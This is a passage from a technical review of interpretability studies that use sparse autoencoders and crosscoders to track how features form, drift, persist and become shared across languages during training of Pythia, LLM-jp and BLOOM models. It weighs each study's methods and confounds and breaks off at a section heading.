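In Pythia-410M, the progress measure of most latents rose smoothly, and Xu and colleagues conclude that features mostly form gradually. Token-level latents had high values from the start, while concept-level latents began low, rose and levelled off. Weak concept-level latents started in between, partly because the measure includes pairs of tokens with the same ending. If the 25 tokens include 10 words ending in "-ing" and 15 in "-ed", half of the 300 pairs compare an ending with itself, which raises the starting value.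 Ge and colleagues, who dated features by decoder norm, saw both gradual and abrupt formation.

A smooth average can hide sudden changes. If each of the 25 tokens joins the cluster abruptly but at a different time, the curve still climbs steadily. When 5 have joined, 10 of the 300 pairs are similar, and when 15 have joined, 105 are. The measure also compares whole activations, so it can rise because the 25 passages have something else in common.

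The same trends appeared when Xu and colleagues compared the autoencoders' codes instead of the model's activations, and when they replaced cosine similarity with measures based on which latents two tokens share. The trends also appeared in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, in four deeper layers of Pythia-410M and in the GPT-2 models, except that in the small GPT-2 model all activations briefly pointed in nearly the same direction early in training. If random tokens have a similarity of 0.98, no latent can score above 0.02, so every feature seems to vanish and come back. Xu and colleagues call this feature collapse and suggest that the optimization settings cause it. The chain of autoencoders is also unreliable around that point, and they recommend relying on the checkpoints after it.

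### Directions that move after the meaning has settled

Xu and colleagues also compared each latent's decoder vector at every checkpoint with its vector at the final one. Early in training, the cosine similarities varied widely and tended to be low. They rose quickly during the emergent phase and levelled off near 1 late in the run. A latent counts as formed once it has a stable meaning that lasts to the final checkpoint, so a maintaining latent counts as formed from the beginning. Many formed latents kept responding to the same text while their decoder vectors changed direction.

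Xu and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but a feature's direction doesn't have to stay fixed. The direction for "century" can rotate without changing how the model processes the word, if later layers adjust with it.

The drift could have three sources. The model may move one feature relative to the others. All the activations may rotate together, which leaves the relations between features unchanged; Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility for fine-tuning. Or the autoencoder may keep changing because it keeps training, as experiments by Ghosh and colleagues on a fixed model suggest. SAE-Track trains it on another 15 million tokens in every round after the first few. Xu and colleagues don't report a simple control, which would be to continue the chain for the same number of rounds on one fixed checkpoint and measure how far the decoder vectors move. The final approach to 1 is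 also not very informative, because every vector has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself.

### Whether the warm start creates the continuity

A warm start could make features look more continuous across checkpoints than they are in the model. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random weights share only some of their latents, so many dictionaries can describe one checkpoint about equally well. A warm start selects one close to the previous checkpoint's dictionary, so latents appear to persist even if the new activations could be described as well without them.

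Xu and colleagues made two checks. They first compared the last autoencoder in the chain with one they had trained in the usual way on the final checkpoint. The two had similar total loss, reconstruction error, explained variance and number of active latents, and the one in the chain converged much faster. This shows that inheritance does little harm to the fit, but not that the two dictionaries contain the same latents, which the results of Ghosh and colleagues give reason to doubt.

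For the second check they ran the chain backwards, starting with the autoencoder for the final checkpoint and passing its weights back through earlier checkpoints. They worried that a dictionary that starts on an untrained network might fill up with token-level latents and leave too little room for the complex features that form later. The progress curves and the alignment of decoder vectors looked much the same in reverse, which is fair evidence against that worry. But the backward chain also inherits its weights at every round, so it can't show what happens without inheritance. And because the comparison concerns the overall shape of the curves, it leaves open whether the two chains have the same latents at, say, step 5,000.

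Brzozowski and Chung provide independent evidence that the starting point affects which dictionary an autoencoder learns. They examined archetypal autoencoders, whose decoder vectors must be close to weighted averages of typical activations. The inventors of this method had reported that separate runs give nearly the same dictionary, but Brzozowski and Chung point out that those runs all began with identical decoder vectors. They then compared runs of an ordinary TopK autoencoder that also started from identical decoder vectors with runs that started from random ones. They measured the average cosine distance between the matched latents of two runs, where 0 means identical dictionaries. On Pythia-160M the distance was 0.200 with random starts and 0.112 with a shared start. On DINOv2, a vision model, it fell from 0.433 to 0.068. In both cases the shared start made the ordinary autoencoder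 more reproducible than the archetypal one. The experiments cover one layer of one language model and a single class of images, with no search over settings, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

They distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where runs with different starting points converge. Only convergence shows that the data determine the result. In their experiment, the distance between two TopK dictionaries with random starts fell steadily to about 0.17 over 50 million tokens, so the dictionaries did converge a fair amount. Researchers could test SAE-Track the same way by starting two chains from different random weights at step 0 and measuring the distance between them at each checkpoint. If the chains converged, the model would be determining the latents. If they stayed apart, much of each latent's history would depend on the first dictionary.

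Bricken and colleagues saw a related problem when they passed a dictionary from a pretrained model to its fine-tuned versions. Latents that responded to very similar text changed strongly both in a comparison with a fine-tuned model and in a baseline without one. Both comparisons began with the same dictionary, so the researchers suspect that these latents were predisposed to change regardless of any change in the model.

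The objection is most serious for Xu and colleagues' claim that a latent keeps its meaning, because the warm start favours that result. The warm start also favours vectors staying where they were, but they still drift. Continued fitting may explain part of that movement. The objection matters least for the progress measure. When this measure compares the model's own activations, it uses only the last autoencoder, and only to choose the 25 tokens, so an autoencoder fitted to the final checkpoint alone could have produced similar curves.

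### Keeping one dictionary frozen

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, fitted a dictionary to only the final checkpoint and applied it unchanged to earlier ones. They used Pythia-12B and 25 checkpoints. The dictionary had 512 latents, of which 211 were ever active, and only one could be active at a time. They fitted it to 26,074 activations, one for each question in two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. A language model labelled the latents, and they kept those whose labels passed a strict test. Using the same dictionary throughout gives each latent a fixed meaning, and no weights pass from one checkpoint to the next.

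Under 3% of these concepts were active in the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 17.5 percentage points between steps 10,000 and 20,000, fell by 31.8 points over the next 10,000 steps and then rose by 55.9 points by step 40,000. By the end it exceeded 99%. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the dip may reflect a reorganisation of the model's representations or a temporary weakening of the optimization. It's hard to believe that the model forgot and relearned so many academic subjects. A simpler explanation is that the frozen dictionary detects only the directions that the finished model uses. If a concept is present at step 30,000 but lies in another direction, as the drift result suggests it might, its latent stays inactive. The late and sudden rise could have the same cause, so the concepts may have formed before these dates, which show when the final directions became readable. He and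 colleagues had a similar difficulty with the output weights of Pythia-160M, where a dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint failed to reconstruct the early ones.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, deal with this by combining a frozen dictionary with separately trained ones. Their models process images, but the procedure would work for text. They record how strongly each latent responds to every image in a set, then apply its encoder unchanged at another checkpoint and calculate the rank correlation between the two lists of responses. They also train a new autoencoder on that checkpoint from scratch and find the latent whose responses correlate best with the original's. The score is the larger of the two correlations. If a feature has rotated, the frozen encoder might give 0.2 and the best new latent 0.8, so the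 feature still counts as present. If the new autoencoder misses the feature, the frozen encoder may still detect it. However, false matches are more likely, because the second correlation is the highest in a whole dictionary and some latent will always correlate a little by chance.

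## Separately trained autoencoders, matched afterwards

Researchers can avoid a warm start by training a new sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and matching the latents afterwards. Inglis tried this on Pythia-70M in *sparse features through time*, a four-week course project from 2024, and concluded that features could be matched across checkpoints. A May 2026 preprint develops the method much further on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Its main claim is that each model has about 50 persistent latents, which form early, last for most of training and matter far more to the model's predictions than other latents.

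The researchers trained one autoencoder for each of four layers at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000), for a total of 28 per model. For Pythia-160M, each autoencoder had 49,152 latents, or 64 per activation dimension, and a TopK rule allowed at most 32 to be active on a token.

### Matching latents by their activity

A feature's direction may rotate during training, so the researchers compared latents by when they are active rather than by the directions of their decoder vectors. They ran the same validation text through both checkpoints and calculated the Pearson correlation between the activations of latents from each checkpoint across all tokens. The correlation is 1 if two latents' activations rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

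*Towards Universality* (2024) had already used this comparison, over a million tokens, to match latents between Pythia and Mamba, which have different architectures. It matched each Pythia latent to the most correlated Mamba latent, so several Pythia latents could share a match. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

As a made-up example, suppose an early dictionary has latents A1, A2 and A3, a later one has B1, B2 and B3, and their correlations are:

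| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.00. Taking the strongest pair first would match A1 with B1 and leave A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.55. The researchers then discard any of the Hungarian algorithm's pairs with a correlation below 0.5, which leaves A3 and B3 without partners. A3 counts as a death, because it was active at the first checkpoint and has no match at the second. B3 counts as a birth. A latent's lineage is the chain of matches that links it to its partners at later checkpoints.

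The pairing affects which latents count as births. If a concept has one latent at the first checkpoint and two at the second, only one of the two can be matched to the earlier latent. The other counts as a birth, even though the model may have learned nothing new.

A lineage can also change its meaning gradually. If latents A, B and C come from successive checkpoints, and B correlates at 0.5 with both A and C, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Matches between neighbouring checkpoints therefore don't guarantee that the first and last latents respond to the same text.

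### Births, deaths and about 50 persistent latents

According to the preprint, features emerge, die and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Part of this gap could come from the spacing of the checkpoints. The first two are 1,000 steps apart, and the other five gaps average 28,400 steps. Even if the same number of new features appeared between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, the rate per step would be 28 times lower after step 1,000.

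But the raw totals also fall. The researchers counted each pairing of a new latent with a token that activates it as one birth. In Pythia-160M there were 1,288,000 births in the early phase of training, 154,000 in the middle phase and 91,000 in the late phase. In Pythia-410M the totals were 1,414,000, 287,000 and 82,000. This is good evidence that turnover slows, although a latent that is active on many tokens is counted many times. It is also unsurprising that a model differs more from its random starting weights than from a later version of itself.

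The study cannot date the early changes more precisely because it used none of Pythia's ten checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000. A latent present at step 1,000 could have formed at step 20 or step 900.

A latent counts as persistent if its lineage is present in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M has 51 such latents and Pythia-410M has 49. Breadth is also a criterion. A latent is broad, or a "root", if its active tokens largely contain those of at least ten other latents, directly or through intermediate ones.

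Of the 51 latents in Pythia-160M, 37 already existed at step 1,000, and the researchers take this as a sign that the persistent set is largely fixed by then. They tested the conclusion by making the definition stricter:

| Checkpoints required, out of six | Persistent latents | Present by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 | 51 | 37 (73%) |
| At least 5 | 43 | 37 (86%) |
| All 6 | 37 | 37 (100%) |

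The researchers conclude that the evidence for early commitment gets stronger as the threshold rises, but their definition guarantees some of the early commitment they report. A latent present at all six checkpoints must be present at step 1,000, which is one of them. The same 37 latents remain in every row, and the stricter rules only remove ones that formed later. Even the loosest rule excludes any feature that forms after step 40,000, because only three checkpoints remain.

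### What the activity threshold leaves out

The researchers matched only latents that were active on at least 0.5% of the validation tokens. At most 32 of a dictionary's 49,152 latents are active on each token, so the average latent is active on no more than 0.065% of tokens. The threshold is nearly eight times that. In Pythia-160M, 2,408 of the 196,608 latents across the four layers passed it at the end of training, so the study follows about 1% of the latents.

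Most detectors of single words, such as the "century" latents Xu and colleagues tracked, would probably fail this test because few words make up 0.5% of all text. In the GPT-2 autoencoders of Gerasimov and colleagues, even the most reproducible latents fell just short of this threshold on average. The preprint's account of births and deaths therefore describes very common patterns and can't show whether rarer features form early or persist.

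### Removing the persistent latents

To test whether the persistent latents matter, the researchers removed all of them at once from every layer and measured the rise in the model's loss. In Pythia-160M, removing the 51 latents raised the loss by 1.00 nat, meaning the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell to 37% of its previous value. They reported that this rise was about 91 times that from removing a comparison group. But when they removed latents one at a time and adjusted for how often each is active, broad and narrow latents had statistically indistinguishable effects.

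Nearly all of the cost comes from latents with no clear meaning. The researchers gave a language model the eight tokens that activated each latent most strongly and asked for a label and a confidence rating. They then split the 51 latents by confidence and removed each group separately:

| Group removed from Pythia-160M | Latents | Rise in loss (nats) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence or artefact | 19 | 0.91 | 0.06 to 2.55 |
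| High or medium confidence | 32 | 0.001 | −0.31 to 0.17 |

The first group responds most strongly to fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, HTML separators and the symbol for undecodable bytes. The second includes a latent for words that open a sentence and frame what follows, such as "Although", "Despite" and "However". Removing all 32 interpretable latents had no measurable effect.

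Without the byte-level group, there is no evidence in Pythia-160M for the claim at issue, that persistent latents are important to the model, although the upper limit of 0.17 allows for a modest effect. The researchers argue that their result holds without this group because the other latents also meet the criteria for persistence, but meeting those criteria doesn't show that the latents are important.

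The interval for the byte-level group is also very wide, so the true increase in loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to two and a half nats. The labels may also be misleading, because all these latents are active on at least one token in 200 and the eight strongest examples need not resemble the rest. A latent that peaks on a damaged character could contribute something ordinary on thousands of other tokens, which might account for the increase.

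In Pythia-410M the size of the effect depends on the comparison group. The researchers removed broad latents from step 1,000 and measured how much error this added to the activations. They compared it with removing the same number of latents from outside the hierarchy of persistent latents and their descendants, and with removing specialised latents from the end of training. The table gives the ratios per latent:

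| Layer of Pythia-410M | Compared with latents outside the hierarchy | Compared with late specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,105 | 6.3 |
| 11 | 1,999 | 0.41 |
| 17 | Too small a baseline to measure | 6.7 |
| 23 | 2,984 | 1.2 |

The ratios in the thousands arise because the latents outside the hierarchy have almost no effect. The late specialists are a harder comparison: the early latents have about six times their effect in two layers, almost the same effect in layer 23, and a smaller one in layer 11. In the joint removals at 410M, removing narrow latents also did more damage than removing the same number of broad latents that did not persist. A large gap between persistent latents and these non-persistent broad latents therefore reflects the weakness of the comparison group as much as the importance of persistence.

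None of the layer 17 latents from step 1,000 became persistent, but removing the broad ones still added measurable error, so a latent can evidently matter to the model without meeting the definition of persistence.

### A layer with no persistent latents

The persistent latents of Pythia-160M are concentrated in the early layers, with 29 in layer 2, 16 in layer 5, and 6 in layer 8. Layer 11, the last layer, has none, and its active latents fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000.

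The model did change at that point. Over the same period, the largest entry in the layer's activations fell from 108 to 15, and the number of dimensions the activations effectively occupy fell from 84 to 28. Neither measurement uses an autoencoder. The model's loss kept falling throughout, so a test of behaviour would not have detected the change.

It is less clear that the features themselves died. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model did worse than when they used the average activation for every token. On a scale where the average scores 0 and the original activations score 1, the reconstruction scored −0.33. An autoencoder that fits this badly can't show which features remain. The researchers trained another on ten times as much data, found 38 active latents instead of 37, and concluded that the collapse is a property of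 the layer. But the score rose to about 0.01, so the fit was still improving.

This collapse also inflates the preprint's claim that the persistent latents "recruit" 64% of all active latents into a hierarchy by the end of training. A latent joins the hierarchy when its active tokens fall largely within those of a broader member. In Pythia-160M, the hierarchy contained 1,396 of 3,115 active latents (45%) at step 80,000 and 1,415 of 2,295 (62%) at step 120,000. It gained only 19 latents, and its share rose because hundreds of latents outside it had become inactive, most of them in layer 11.

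### Predicting which latents will persist

The researchers also tested whether the latents that will persist can be recognised at step 1,000. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to the activity of the 3,198 latents active in Pythia-160M at that step, 37 of which later counted as persistent. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.80, and for Pythia-410M it was 0.83. An AUC of 0.80 means that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen future persistent latent above a randomly chosen other latent 80% of the time. The AUC stayed between 0.74 and 0.79 when the researchers tested the classifier on a layer left out of the fitting.

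A good ranking doesn't make it easy to find 37 latents among 3,198:

| Top-ranked latents selected | Persistent latents found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 74 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 185 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 370 | 17 | 4.3 |

The top 37 latents include nine times as many persistent ones as a random selection would, but 33 of the 37 are not persistent. Selecting more than a tenth of all active latents still misses over half of the persistent ones.

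The strongest predictor is how widely a latent's activity is spread, followed by how many other latents it contains. Among latents born by step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, 43% of the most widely active quarter survived to the end of the run, against 0.6% of the least widely active quarter. But breadth is also one of the criteria for the persistent set, so some of its predictive power comes from how that set is defined.

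### Function before direction

The preprint's most interesting claim is that what a feature responds to stabilises long before the feature's direction does. The researchers compared each persistent latent across neighbouring checkpoints. They measured the change in function as 1 minus the correlation between its activity at the two checkpoints, and the change in direction as the cosine distance between its decoder vectors. By step 1,000 the change in function was within 5% of its value at the end of training, while the change in direction kept shrinking over the whole run.

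This agrees with the drift that Xu and colleagues saw in SAE-Track, even though no dictionary here inherited its weights from the previous one. The matching rule makes this result more likely, though. The researchers pair latents by their activity and reject any pair with a correlation below 0.5, so the measured change in function can never exceed 0.5. Latents whose function changed more than that are counted as deaths. The rule doesn't limit how far the decoder vectors can move. If the researchers had matched latents by direction and then measured activity, the directions would have looked more stable.

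The steady decline in how much the directions change is harder to explain this way. If the decoder vectors differed only because of noise from fitting separate dictionaries of the same size on the same amount of text, the differences should stay roughly constant during training. Some of the movement is therefore probably in the model, although the comparison doesn't show whether individual features moved or the whole set of activations rotated.

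### Whether unmatched latents are deaths or noise

A match between separately trained dictionaries is stronger evidence of continuity in the model than a match after a warm start, because each dictionary starts from its own random weights and nothing in the procedure encourages a latent to stay the same. However, some births and deaths come from fitting the dictionaries rather than from changes in the model, since even two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint differ.

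The small amount of training data makes this problem worse. The standard autoencoder in the preprint was trained on 128,000 tokens, so each latent was active about 83 times on average during training. Ghosh and colleagues used at least 5 million tokens, 39 times as many. Even so, only 1.7% of the latents in their 5-million-token BatchTopK autoencoder for Pythia-160M matched the reference dictionary at a cosine similarity of 0.7, and 7.8% at 0.5. Matching by activity may yield more matches, but dictionaries fitted to as little text as the preprint used are likely to differ a great deal for reasons unrelated to the model.

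TopK also adds noise. Li (2026) examined five pairs of public TopK autoencoders on small Pythia models, each pair covering two neighbouring layers, in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. Removing one latent at the first layer changed which latents were active at the second in 74% to 89% of cases, because many latents lie just below the cut-off. Small differences between checkpoints could also switch latents on and off, and so lower the correlation between latents that represent the same concept.

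Artifacts of fitting the autoencoders could also explain the persistent set. The latents that different dictionaries agree on tend to be the frequently active ones, as *Position* (2025) found for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose found that the most active latents recurred in all nine of their dictionaries, although many latents found in only one dictionary were also active often. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that reproducible latents matter more to a model's predictions than unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. All of these results come from finished models.

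Together they predict much of what the preprint reports. If seven dictionaries were fitted to seven copies of one finished model, the latents that matched from one dictionary to the next would be mostly broad, and removing them would do more damage than removing the rest. A researcher could mistake them for long-lived features. The damage from removing persistent latents may therefore reflect how reliably autoencoders find them and have little to do with their age.

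The preprint's controls partly address this. It repeats the analysis from independent starting weights, three more times for Pythia-160M and twice for Pythia-410M, and also tries an autoencoder with a larger training budget. The number of persistent latents varied by at most 12%. In every repetition, at least 70% of them were broad latents already present at step 1,000, and the gap in the effect of removal at 410M reappeared. These repetitions show that the overall pattern is stable, but not that the same 51 latents persist each time, since two runs can each produce about 50 latents and have few in common.

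Another control shuffles the tokens in a latent's activity record to show how much correlation arises by chance, but it does not measure how much two dictionaries trained on the same model differ. To measure that, the researchers could fit several autoencoders with different seeds to one checkpoint and match them as if they came from different steps. Every birth and death this reported would be an error, and subtracting the number of errors from the totals would give a better estimate of how many features the model gained and lost. No independent group appears to have run this test or repeated the study. Inglis's earlier work on Pythia-70M used the same general approach but did not test the claim about persistent latents.

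## Features that become shared between languages

Pythia learned from English text, but a model trained on several languages can represent one concept more than once, for example with one feature for "house" in English text and another for "casa" in Spanish text. Later in training, it may have a single feature that responds to both words. Researchers often say that the features have merged, but this can happen in two ways. The shared feature may replace the two older ones, which is strict merging, or it may form while they stay in use, which might be called addition. The number of shared features rises in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether the older features are still in use.

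### Counting bilingual latents without matching them

LLM-jp is a family of open models trained mostly on English and Japanese. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, studied the 1.8-billion-parameter version at six checkpoints: steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240, the last of the run. They trained a separate TopK autoencoder at each checkpoint on the output of layer 12 of 24, using Wikipedia text that was half English and half Japanese. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents, with 32 active per token.

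They collected up to 50 texts that activated each latent most strongly. A latent counted as English if at least 90% of this text was English, as Japanese if at least 90% was Japanese, and as mixed otherwise. They then compared the share of each type from one checkpoint to the next, without matching individual latents. This avoids much of the seed problem, because two dictionaries can contain different latents and still have similar proportions of each type. Fitting several seeds per checkpoint would show how similar those proportions are.

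A mixed latent isn't necessarily bilingual in any useful sense, since a latent that responds to random words in both languages is also mixed. In the extended version of the study, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, therefore added a score for how coherent a latent's meaning is. For each latent $i$, they collect the tokens that activate it to at least 70% of its maximum and group tokens with similar embeddings into clusters. The score, which they call monosemanticity, is

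$$R_i = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{cluster}}(i)}{H_{\text{token}}(i)}$$

The entropy $H$ measures how evenly the latent's activity is spread over clusters (in the numerator) or tokens (in the denominator). In the paper's example, a latent responds to "dog" 50% of the time, "cat" 40% and "hat" 10%, which gives a token entropy of 0.41. "Dog" and "cat" form one cluster with 90% of the activity, so the cluster entropy is 0.14 and the score is $1 - 0.14/0.41 = 0.66$.

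The score behaves oddly for some simple latents. A latent that responds to a single token gets 1 by definition, but if it also responds to one unrelated token 1% of the time, the two entropies are equal and the score drops to 0. The score therefore works better as an average over thousands of latents than as a measure of any single one.

### Separate languages first, shared meanings later

Both versions of the study found the same sequence. At the start, most latents were mixed, meaning they responded to both English and Japanese, and had no clear meaning. One at step 100 responded to parts of "Earl", "pollution" and the Japanese for "Japan's". Then the shares of English and Japanese latents grew and their meanings became clearer. At step 10,000, one latent responded to the English word "known" and another to the Japanese word for "equipment". Later the share of mixed latents rose again,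 but now the words each one responded to were related in meaning. In the finished model with 3.7 billion weights, one latent responded to "assign", "assigned" and the Japanese word for "assign".

Inaba and colleagues place the boundaries between these stages at about 400 million and 4 billion tokens for layer 14 of the 3.7-billion-weight model. The finished model had seen about 2 trillion tokens, so the stage in which the languages develop separately ends after roughly 0.2% of training, and the "late" stage covers almost all of the run.

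In the first version, the researchers also labelled 100 latents per checkpoint by hand. Latents for single tokens became more common up to the middle checkpoints, and latents for broader concepts became more common from then on. This agrees with the progression from simple to complex features in the English-language studies, though the labels are subjective and the sample is small.

These results compare populations of latents, so they can show that shared latents became more common but not that English and Japanese latents merged. Suppose a dictionary has 14,000 English latents, 14,000 Japanese ones and 4,768 mixed ones, and a later dictionary has 12,000, 12,000 and 8,768. Perhaps 2,000 pairs of latents merged, and 2,000 other mixed latents filled the freed places. But the model may instead have kept every English and Japanese feature and added 4,000 shared ones, and the dictionary, which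 has a fixed size, would then have had to drop other latents to make room.

The activation threshold also affects the count. If a latent responds strongly to "assign" and half as strongly to its Japanese translation, only the English word passes the 70% cut-off and the latent counts as English. If the Japanese response later grows enough to pass the cut-off, the latent counts as mixed, even though it responded to both languages all along.

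### Middle layers and larger models

The extended study covered all layers of five models with between 150 million and 3.7 billion weights. Bilingual latents were most common in the middle layers. In the lower layers of the largest model, many latents were mixed but incoherent. One responded to both "on" and the Japanese word for "Antarctica". Latents in the upper layers tended to belong to one language and to cover multi-token phrases, such as "brick and sandstone" or parts of a Japanese address.

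Early in training, latents in all the models became specific to one language. The share of mixed-language latents in the middle layers then rose much less in the 150-million-weight model than in the largest one. Inaba and colleagues conclude that small models develop almost no bilingual features.

Part of this difference could come from the dictionaries, which had 32,768 latents for every model. According to the first version of the study, a dictionary that is too small can merge distinct concepts into one latent, and one that is too large can split a concept. A fixed-size dictionary is relatively small for a large model with many features, so merged concepts could make the model look more bilingual than it is. Scaling the dictionary with the model would test this.

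### Inserting the final model's latents into an early one

To test whether bilingual latents matter, Inaba and colleagues added parts of the finished 3.7-billion-weight model's activations to those of an earlier checkpoint of the same model. They call this checkpoint mid-training, but it is from step 10,000, after about 40 billion tokens, or 2% of the run. Both models read the same text. At layer 14, the researchers encoded the finished model's activation with its autoencoder, kept only 5,000 latents of one type, and added a tenth of the result to the early model's activation.

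They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss (lower is better), and scored translations with COMET-22, an automatic metric (higher is better).

| Latents added | Perplexity, English | Perplexity, Japanese | English to Japanese | Japanese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 25.78 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| English | 18.53 | 25.64 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| Japanese | 18.65 | 25.33 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
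| Mixed | 18.36 | 25.20 | 62.5 | 57.2 |

Mixed latents helped most, beating English latents on English text and Japanese latents on Japanese text. The order was the same at other strengths and with fewer latents. But the gains were small, about 2% of perplexity, and the experiment doesn't control for how often the latents are active. If the 5,000 mixed latents are active on more tokens than the English ones, they transfer more of the finished model's activation, whether or not their meanings are bilingual.

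English latents also improved perplexity on Japanese by 0.14, almost as much as on English (0.17). This is surprising because they were chosen for being active mostly on English. One possible cause is the autoencoder's constant offset, which the decoder formula adds regardless of which latents are selected. Inserting the offset alone, or 5,000 random latents, as a control would show how much of the gain depends on the type of latent.

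### BLOOM's latents for agreement

Bayazit and colleagues use crosscoders, which let them follow individual latents. They applied the method they had used for English grammar to BLOOM-1B, using checkpoints at 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens. Accuracy on agreement jumped at 6 billion tokens and levelled off after 55 billion. Their main crosscoder covers the last three checkpoints and reads layer 12 of 24. It fits the finished model better than their Pythia crosscoder did, raising the loss by only 0.22.

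The study ranked latents for English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic by their effect on the model's choice of verb form, then counted how many of the top ten each pair of languages shared. After 6 billion training tokens, the overlap was moderate. At 55 billion it fell slightly for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. By 341 billion it had risen well above its earlier level, especially among these four languages, which share the Latin script. Accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints, so the increased overlap didn't come with a clear gain on the task.

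Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the other languages. Bayazit and colleagues suggest this is partly because of their different scripts and more complex agreement. In Hindi, a verb can agree with its subject or its object depending on aspect (whether the action is complete). Almost all of Hindi's top latents respond only to Hindi, for example to its markers of possession or completed action, and most of its overlap with other languages comes from punctuation. Hindi also made up only 2% of the crosscoder's training text, compared with 15% for French. The researchers labelled each latent's languages using the examples that activated it most strongly, so they could easily miss a weaker response to a rare language.

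### What the dip and the rise consist of

The published lists of top latents suggest that much of the overlap between English and French has little to do with grammar. At least seven latents on both lists have 90% or more of their effect at 341 billion tokens. Two of them detect punctuation or brackets, and the other five have no description. Two other latents on both lists have almost all their effect at 6 billion tokens, and both detect punctuation.

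This could explain the dip. By 55 billion tokens, the early punctuation latents had lost their effect, and the later group hadn't yet gained any. This explanation is tentative because the lists pool several kinds of agreement, while the overlap counts treat each kind separately. Even so, it weakens the case that the rise reflects a shared grammar, unless some of the five undescribed latents are grammatical.

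A few latents on the lists do look like shared grammar. One detects relative pronouns such as "that", "who" and the Spanish "que". Another responds to the beginnings of clauses, and a third to verbs followed by a particle or preposition. In the crosscoder for the last three checkpoints, each of these latents has roughly a quarter to two fifths of its effect at each checkpoint, so they were already in use at 6 billion tokens, less than 2% of the way through the run. Bayazit and colleagues present the third as an example from the final stages, but its effects don't support that.

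### Merging or addition

A crosscoder could detect merging, which a comparison of populations can't. If two features merged, an English latent and a French latent for the same concept would lose their effect while a shared latent gained it. The shared latent should be active on roughly the tokens that activated the other two. A crosscoder uses the same latent activations for every checkpoint, so a latent can't respond only to English at one checkpoint and to both languages at the next. If a feature of the model broadened in that way, the crosscoder would probably show an old latent losing its effect as a new one gained it.

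Bayazit and colleagues conclude that language-specific features merge into cross-lingual ones, but in their clearest example, a shared feature seems to form while the English one remains. In the crosscoder for the checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens, a latent for the English word "that" matters at both checkpoints. A latent for "who", "that" and their equivalents in four other languages matters only at 6 billion. In the crosscoder for the last three checkpoints, an English "that" latent still has 24% of its effect at the end of training, alongside the shared latent for relative pronouns.

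Another example counts against merging, because a latent for plural nouns in six languages has 83% of its effect at 6 billion tokens and only 3% at 341 billion. The lists do include an English latent for the main verb that fades similarly, but to count this as merging, one would also need a French latent that fades with it and a shared latent that replaces both.

Even such a pattern could be an artefact of this crosscoder's L1 penalty. A control from *ChronoLens* (2026), which applies crosscoders to differences between periods and between languages, would help here. *ChronoLens* fits a second crosscoder to conditions with no systematic difference and counts the latents that look specific to one condition. It relies on the real crosscoder only if that one has at least twice as many such latents.

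### Shared neurons and the limits of capacity

Neurons can be tracked through training without a learned dictionary of features, because each neuron keeps its place in the network. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) measured how well each neuron in BLOOM's feed-forward layers predicts whether a sentence contains a given concept, using 200 concepts such as "house" and "earthquake". The paper scored the neurons separately for each language and correlated the scores between languages. In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, the correlations were fairly weak at step 1,000 and much stronger by step 400,000, as the same neurons came to specialise in the same concepts across languages.

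Script was important here too, with a marked divide between languages that use the Latin alphabet and those that don't. It wasn't the only factor, since Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu were closely aligned despite having four different scripts. The sharing also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers manipulated neurons they had identified from Spanish text in a later checkpoint, the model produced English text about the same concept.

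These results, like the crosscoder's, support a growth in sharing, but they use different evidence. The correlation would rise whether shared neurons replaced language-specific ones or were added alongside them. Riemenschneider and Frank hypothesise merging. Because the same neuron can be followed through training, they could test this by checking whether neurons that specialise in a concept only in Spanish at step 1,000 later lose that role.

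Their explanation is that a model with limited capacity doesn't have room for a separate representation of every concept in every language, so it compresses them by learning to share representations. Inaba and colleagues found that smaller models share less, although this explanation would seem to predict that they share more. The explanation could still hold if the smallest models never represent many concepts well enough in either language to have anything to share. Comparing models of different sizes on concepts that all of them have learned in both languages would test this.

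## A crosscoder fitted to the output weights instead of the activations

The dictionaries in the previous sections describe a model's activations. The model turns its final activations into a prediction by multiplying them by another weight matrix, the readout, which also starts out random and changes during pretraining. If a researcher dates a skill by the first checkpoint that gives the right answers, the date therefore depends on the readout as well as the features. In an October 2026 preprint, He and colleagues tried to separate the two, partly by fitting a crosscoder to the readout.

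### Why a logit changes

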